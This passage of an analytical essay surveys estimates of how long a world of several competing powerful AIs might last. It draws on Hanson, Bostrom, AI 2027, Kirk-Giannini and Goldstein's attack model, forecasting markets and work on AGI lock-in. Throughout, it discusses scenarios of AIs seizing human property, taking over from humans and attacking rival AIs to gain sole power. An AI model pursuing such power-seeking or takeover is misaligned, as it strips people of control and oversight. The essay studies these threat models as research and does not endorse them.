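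Caplan makes a similar calculation with generations instead of moves. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and about a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the annual risk would be around 40%. A risk that seems negligible to each em generation could therefore become alarming within a single human generation. Hanson replies that he offered only a "reasonable hope" that people would keep their wealth, and that he can say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan himself doubts that the danger is so great, because he expects people to choose docile minds to copy.

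### Choosing a clock

People who hope to bargain with rival AI factions need calendar time. A cabinet meeting weekly would meet 78 times during the imagined order, and the factions would make about two moves between meetings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares uneven acceleration to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. People would be under more pressure to act on each development, with less time to understand it.

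An AI faction that wants to know whether its rivals keep their agreements would learn more by counting their chances to break them than by counting years. If the rivals have had 150 chances to break a treaty and have kept it every time, that is useful evidence, even if only eighteen months have passed. The faction could reasonably call the order long-lasting, and a government that needed four years to negotiate a settlement could just as reasonably call it brief.

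Counting moves could also make the faction overconfident. A record of 150 peaceful moves over eighteen months is weak evidence about dangers that can take years to develop, such as a rival's new chip factories or a change in the laws that govern the order's power supply.

Economic doublings are more useful for judging how long today's balance of resources will matter. After 1.5 doublings, total output is about 2.8 times what it was, so the original output still equals about a third of the total. After eighteen monthly doublings, as in Hanson's scenario, output would be about 260,000 times as large, and a faction's original factories would hardly matter. A treaty that divided influence by the factions' starting strength could become outdated much sooner in the second case.

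Subjective years matter more than calendar years for judging whether a treaty partner will still have the same aims. Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible and retire within a few subjective centuries, so their successors would carry out most of a treaty that lasted 1,500 subjective years. Other AI systems might not age this way, but they could still learn things that changed their plans.

Minds that run slowly are still exposed to the dangers that faster minds create. Hanson notes that the instability of the em civilisation would limit how long both biological humans and slow-running retired ems could expect to live. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical em that has retired to a thousandth of human speed to make its savings last. It might have only a few subjective minutes of retirement before a war among faster minds destroyed the data centre it ran on.

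## Published estimates of how long a multipolar AI world would last

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of how many years several powerful AIs would coexist. Hanson's estimate of a year or two is for the length of an economic era, which could contain several balances of power or none. Other writers give odds that one AI will end up in control, or argue that the world will tend towards one power or several, without giving a time. Most of them call a world multipolar if it has two or more powerful AIs, so the word has that wider sense here.

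### The few figures in years

Few published estimates exist, partly because most scenarios in which very capable AI arrives soon lean towards a single winner, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out. Those scenarios include no long-lasting balance of power whose duration could be estimated.

The clearest estimate comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. Its entry on competition among several AI powers gives the scenario a probability of 20–30% and, with low confidence, a duration of 10 to 20 years before it resolves. The scenario draws on the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years, so the estimate implies that the AI version would resolve roughly two to four times as fast. That is far less than the 100-fold or 1,000-fold speedup people often imagine for AI.

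In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. The treaty comes in 2028 in one ending and 2029 in the other, within about two years of the first superintelligence. In the darker ending, the AIs then take over from humans. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to choose a single date for each ending even if they would accept a wide range, so the dates show what they found plausible but don't indicate how confident they were.

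*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives about even odds that the world will have settled into a stable geopolitical state by the end of 2031, soon after the first superintelligences or even before them. Before that, there might be a temporary global moratorium or a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. But this is an estimate of when the transition will end, and the stable state that follows could still contain several powers.

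### Why one power might emerge

According to a reader's 2020 summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two ways several superintelligences could give way to one. A second technological leap might give one of them a decisive advantage over the rest, or they might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to share the resources of space.

Neither route comes with a date, but an estimate based on the first would need two numbers, the average time between large leaps and the probability that a leap is decisive. Nobody has good evidence for either. If decisive leaps are a matter of chance, the average length of the order is the first number divided by the second. With a leap every five years and a one-in-four chance that it decides the contest, the order would last about 20 years on average. With a leap every six months and the same chance, it would last about two years.

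Shulman suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that owners could copy emulated brains cheaply, and that competition would from the start favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. This is a good reason to expect billions of AIs to form only a few factions, but a weaker reason to expect a single faction, because several such groups could hold each other in check.

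Ben Hoffman's *Paths to singleton*, from about 2016, makes the best-known claim about the direction of change, that a multipolar world can become a singleton but a singleton is always stable. Hoffman allows that a multipolar world could persist.

A change that can happen in only one direction may still take a very long time. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the multipolar world lasts 100 years on average, and if it is 50%, two years. The change may also never happen. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first year and halves every year after that because the factions get better at defending themselves. The chance that the order ever ends is then about 35%.

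Hoffman also explains how expectations could end a multipolar world sooner. If even one AI project believes it could win everything, the others have to join the race in self-defence, even if they think it is wrong. Secrecy makes this worse, because each project must also prepare for rivals it doesn't know about. Projects can also combine to stop a leader if they notice early enough that it is pulling ahead, though the coalitions against Assyria usually did not form in time.

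More recently, ninjahawk made a much stronger claim in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, which describes a theory and ten simulation scripts. It concludes that a single dominant agent is "the inevitable long-run attractor" wherever agents can improve themselves recursively, and that the winner is the first agent to cross a critical threshold of capability.

A simple growth model shows how much such a result can depend on one assumption. Let an agent's strength *C* grow at the rate

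d*C*/d*t* = *rC*^*p*

where *r* sets the overall speed and *p* measures how much being strong helps an agent to grow. Suppose the leader starts out twice as strong as its rival. The table shows its lead once the rival has grown 100-fold.

| Value of *p* | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | The leader's strength becomes infinite before this point |

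Growth alone therefore produces a single winner only if *p* is above 1, since laggards catch up when it is below 1. At *p* = 1.2, three equal rivals together are stronger than the leader at the start but have less than half its strength by the end, so a coalition would have to act early. None of this determines how long the process would take, because *r* could be large or small.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considers the same mechanism for countries in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a leading country could eventually produce nearly all the world's output without conquering anyone, but the followers gain if technology spreads quickly. A dominant country would not necessarily mean a dominant AI, because several factions could compete inside it or one faction could operate in many countries.

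### Why a balance might last

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, is one of the few writers to discuss a lasting balance directly. Wu imagines AI systems with different goals, none able to destroy or control the others, and assumes this situation is "stable for a significant amount of time", without claiming it would last forever. Wu's arguments support a separate point, that several AIs might emerge and be able to resist the leader.

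The best of these arguments is that countering a breakthrough usually takes less time than using it to dominate. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test a bomb until July 1945, and having the bomb did not give it control of the world. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

That example depends partly on American restraint, since the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. Wu accepts Bostrom's point that an AI might lack the doubts and internal quarrels that hold human organisations back. Rivals might also have less time to respond, since at a speed factor of 100 the four-year monopoly would last about two weeks.

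Wu adds that physical limits would slow a leader down, and estimates that the 2016 version of the Go program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 watts for its human opponent. But rivals need electricity too, so a shortage preserves a balance only if it slows the leader more than the others.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge says the balance among AI systems depends on how AI improves. Without recursive self-improvement, perhaps trillions of AI systems could compete in some kind of economic or military equilibrium, a world Millidge calls "AI polytheism". Millidge thinks the single-AI future is fairly well understood, but that nobody really knows what AI polytheism would look like. Millidge presents it as a possibility to study and does not estimate how long the equilibrium would hold.

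Whether self-improvement breaks the balance depends on how many rounds of it fit into the leader's head start. If each round requires training a new model for four months, a ten-week lead is too short for even one. If AIs can improve the software around a model every day, the same lead allows 70 rounds. A leader that improves by 1% a round would double its strength before its rival started.

Biology offers some reason to expect variety to survive even fierce competition. A predator that becomes too successful runs short of prey, and the surviving prey tend to be those best at escaping it. Many strategies become less effective as they become more common, which gives other strategies a chance to succeed. AI factions might likewise specialise, with one strong in chip design and another in cyber defence.

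General intelligence could be an exception if a sufficiently able AI could copy every rival's strategy and fill each niche with its own specialists. The world would still contain many kinds of AI, but a single power would control them all. However, an AI can't copy a rival's position, such as control of a chip factory, even if it knows exactly how the rival gained it.

### Attack, defence and head start

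*The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, gives the most detailed model of how many powers would emerge. They assume AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such AI has an incentive to disable every rival before any can interfere, and the next to protect itself before that happens.

In the simplest version, the outcome depends on three lengths of time. *A* is how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, *D* is how long the laggard needs to prepare a defence, and *L* is the leader's head start. The leader attacks before the defence is ready, and so becomes the only power, if

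*A* < *L* + *D*

In the model, an AI needs the same amount of time to become capable of either action, so that time does not affect the outcome. Faster AI progress therefore changes the outcome only if it changes one of the other three times.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader always wins if its head start is longer than the attack time or if it can attack faster than its rival can defend. They give the example of someone who expects a head start of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long. After allowing for some doubt about each estimate, that person should put the chance of a single power at 92% or more. They use this figure to illustrate the model, not as their own forecast.

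They also treat the three times as uncertain quantities that follow a bell curve. The last row below applies their method to a longer head start.

| Average head start | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Nearly 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 75% |

Doubling the head start from 15 to 30 units turns an almost certain balance into a probable victory for the leader. If each unit is a day, the tipping point is 27 days. The leading AI developers of late 2026 are weeks or months apart on benchmarks, so their gaps could be shorter or longer than that. But benchmark gaps are a poor measure of the head start *L*, which starts when an AI able to act for itself comes into existence.

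If two AIs emerged at the same time, the outcome would depend on whether attack or defence was faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think cyberattacks have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker uses. Defence catches up when the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so they recommend automated repair to favour a multipolar outcome.

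The simple model does not include relative strength. Bostrom had argued that accelerating progress would help the leader. If an AI needs nine months to get from human level to a crossover point and another three to reach strong superintelligence, a project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. This makes no difference in the model, because an attack takes the same time however capable the leader has become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a model in which strength affected the odds might produce a different result.

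They then let the AIs choose whether to attack. Let *W* be the value to the leader of attacking and winning, *F* the value of attacking and failing, and *N* the value of not attacking. An AI that maximises expected value attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

With *W* = 100 and *N* = 50, the leader attacks at any chance of success above 17% if failure does little harm (*F* = 40), but needs a chance above 75% if failure brings heavy retaliation (*F* = −100). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders nearly always to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They suggest that a failed attacker might lose trade with its rivals, and nuclear retaliation could also serve as a penalty.

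Two further changes favour a balance. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because an unknown leader may already be preparing to attack it. An AI with many rivals also has to beat all of them. If its chance against each of ten rivals were 92%, and the contests were independent, its chance against all ten would be only 43%. That chance could be much higher if the rivals ran similar software, because the AI might then be able to defeat them all by exploiting one shared flaw.

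Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model. They defend this with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational states may fight when they can hide their strength or can't bind themselves to keep a deal. A laggard gains nothing by making concessions if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. This is a real obstacle to bargaining, but it weakens if AIs can inspect one another or build a way to enforce their agreements.

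The more serious gap for estimating duration is that the contest happens only once. A completed defence protects an AI against every later attacker, so a multipolar world in the model can never end. The model therefore gives only the chance that a multipolar world will begin, and it excludes, among other things, Bostrom's second leap.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome because they think it would be better for people. If one AI in ten shared human values, a single winner would have only a 10% chance of sharing them, but a large population of AIs would almost certainly include some that did. Those AIs could speak for humanity, and people could join coalitions with them. This benefit would last only as long as those AIs did, and the model can't be used to estimate how long that would be.

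### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters have estimated the odds that one power will dominate rather than several, but the questions they answered differ more than they appear to. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) adds "as opposed to a multipolar world" in brackets. Its forecast was 50% in October 2024, with 54 forecasters and a range of 17% to 74%. By November 2025 it was 33%, with 59 forecasters. A fall of 17 points with only five more forecasters suggests that the estimate is not very stable.

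The question is due to resolve in 2050, so a multipolar order that broke down in 2060 would presumably count the same as one that lasted a thousand years.

A play-money market on the site Manifold has higher odds but covers a different event. *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64% in December 2025, as it had in April. The full question is whether the first superintelligence will be alone for long enough to become "more powerful than any single government". The market has only 18 traders.

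Jacy Anthis, whose prediction the market is based on, explained that the result depends only on the order of three events: the creation of the first superintelligence, the moment it becomes more powerful than any government, and the creation of a second superintelligence. Anything that happens between two superintelligences after that does not affect the result.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from the odds about how long several superintelligences would coexist. The answer would be no if the second one appeared a day before the first overtook the strongest government, even if the first destroyed it a week later, and yes if the second appeared a day after, even if the two then shared the world for centuries. The remaining 36% is the chance that there will be rivals early on, whether the balance between them lasts a week or a millennium.

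In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90% of the value that people could otherwise preserve, but not how long such worlds would last. One commenter, Ozzie Gooen, said that reasonable rivals could have smart AIs negotiate for them. Another, Paolo Bova, expected competitors to cut corners on safety even when they bore much of the risk themselves. Both answers depend partly on how long a multipolar world lasts, because competition takes time to erode values and negotiators need time to reach a deal.

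### Could a treaty freeze a divided world?

The longest figures come from work on whether AI could make institutions permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could run an institution that pursues fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

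Such an institution could avoid succession crises and prevent later generations from reinterpreting its rules. It could store exact copies of the AIs that first understood its goals and run a fresh copy whenever a dispute arose about what the founders meant. It could also compare the copies regularly and repair any that had changed.

A small calculation shows why regular repair is so powerful. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of its goals and compares them daily, and that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If one copy goes wrong, the other two outvote it. The goals are lost only if two fail on the same day, which has a probability of about

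3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

That is once in roughly 900 million years, and more copies would make the interval longer. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a design flaw common to all of them could make the system fail on its first day. The copies would also preserve any mistake in the original goals as reliably as everything else.

The protected goals could be those of a single ruler, but they could also be the terms of a treaty that gives each of several AI factions its own territory and computers. Such a division could outlast any historical balance of power, because the factions would no longer have to maintain it by arming and forming alliances. A higher speed factor would not necessarily shorten it, because the institution would be designed to prevent any number of moves from changing the outcome.

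Whether this order would still be multipolar depends partly on the definition. Commenting on Hoffman's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to classify a world in which actors with different goals cooperate so well that they behave as one. Hoffman agreed that the line was blurry. He gave the example of AIs that jointly build an oversight system that could take over any of them at will but only enforces their agreement. Consensus-1 is a fictional version of the same idea. Both would be singletons by Bostrom's definition, although the factions under them might keep separate goals and property.

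Such an enforcer would solve Fearon's problem of broken promises, but only once it was stronger than any single faction. Until then, each side would have to hand over power while its rivals could still attack.

Once the factions had signed, people would have much less leverage over them, whichever definition applied. But if the treaty already included guarantees for people, those guarantees could last as long as the treaty did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people prepare them early.

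### The estimates compared

The table puts claims about time first, then probabilities, then claims about direction only.

| Author or source | Date | Claim | Reasoning | Assumed speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longterm Wiki | Undated | Competition resolves in 10–20 years | Scenario judgement | No sudden takeover |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Rivals agree on a joint successor within about two years | Story | Very fast |
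| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Undated | A stable state follows soon after the first superintelligences | Scenario judgement | Even odds of superintelligence by about the end of 2031 |
| Wu | 2022 | Competition is stable for "a significant amount of time" | Assumption | Slow enough for rivals to respond |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | 2022 | An agreed order could last millions of years | Engineering argument | Any, once AGI exists |
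| Metaculus | November 2025 | 33% chance of a singleton | Pooled judgement | Not specified |
| Manifold market | December 2025 | 64% chance that the first superintelligence overtakes every government before a second exists | Pooled judgement | Not specified |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 2023 | 92% or more for a single power, with example inputs | Model of attack, defence and head start | Cancels out |
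| Shulman | 2010 | Competition favours tightly coordinated groups of copies | Evolutionary argument | Copying is cheap |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | 2014 | A second leap or a treaty could leave one power | Conceptual argument | Another large leap is possible |
| Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton* | About 2016 | Several powers can become one, but not the reverse | Conceptual argument | Fast or slow |
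| Davidson | 2025 | One country could outgrow the rest | Growth model | Growth keeps accelerating |
| ninjahawk | Undated | One dominant agent is inevitable | Simulations | Recursive self-improvement |
| Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* | 2026 | Many AIs might compete in an equilibrium | Conditional scenario | No recursive self-improvement |

Only the wiki states a range of years for how long competition would last, though the dates in the plot of *AI 2027* imply one. None of the claims is based on the measured lengths of past multipolar orders. The growth models and the attack model could produce durations if someone supplied realistic rates and let the contest repeat, but they were used to study who wins.

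The claims also differ on whether a merger ends the order. Bostrom counts unification by treaty as a way to form a singleton, so for him it does. A merger would also end the order under Wu's definition, which requires separate goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave mergers out, and neither forecasting question is clear about them. This choice can affect the estimated duration more than any speed factor. The multipolar order in *AI 2027* lasts about two years if its deal counts as an ending. But if a treaty that leaves each side its own share counts as a continuation, a similar deal could preserve the division for the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible.
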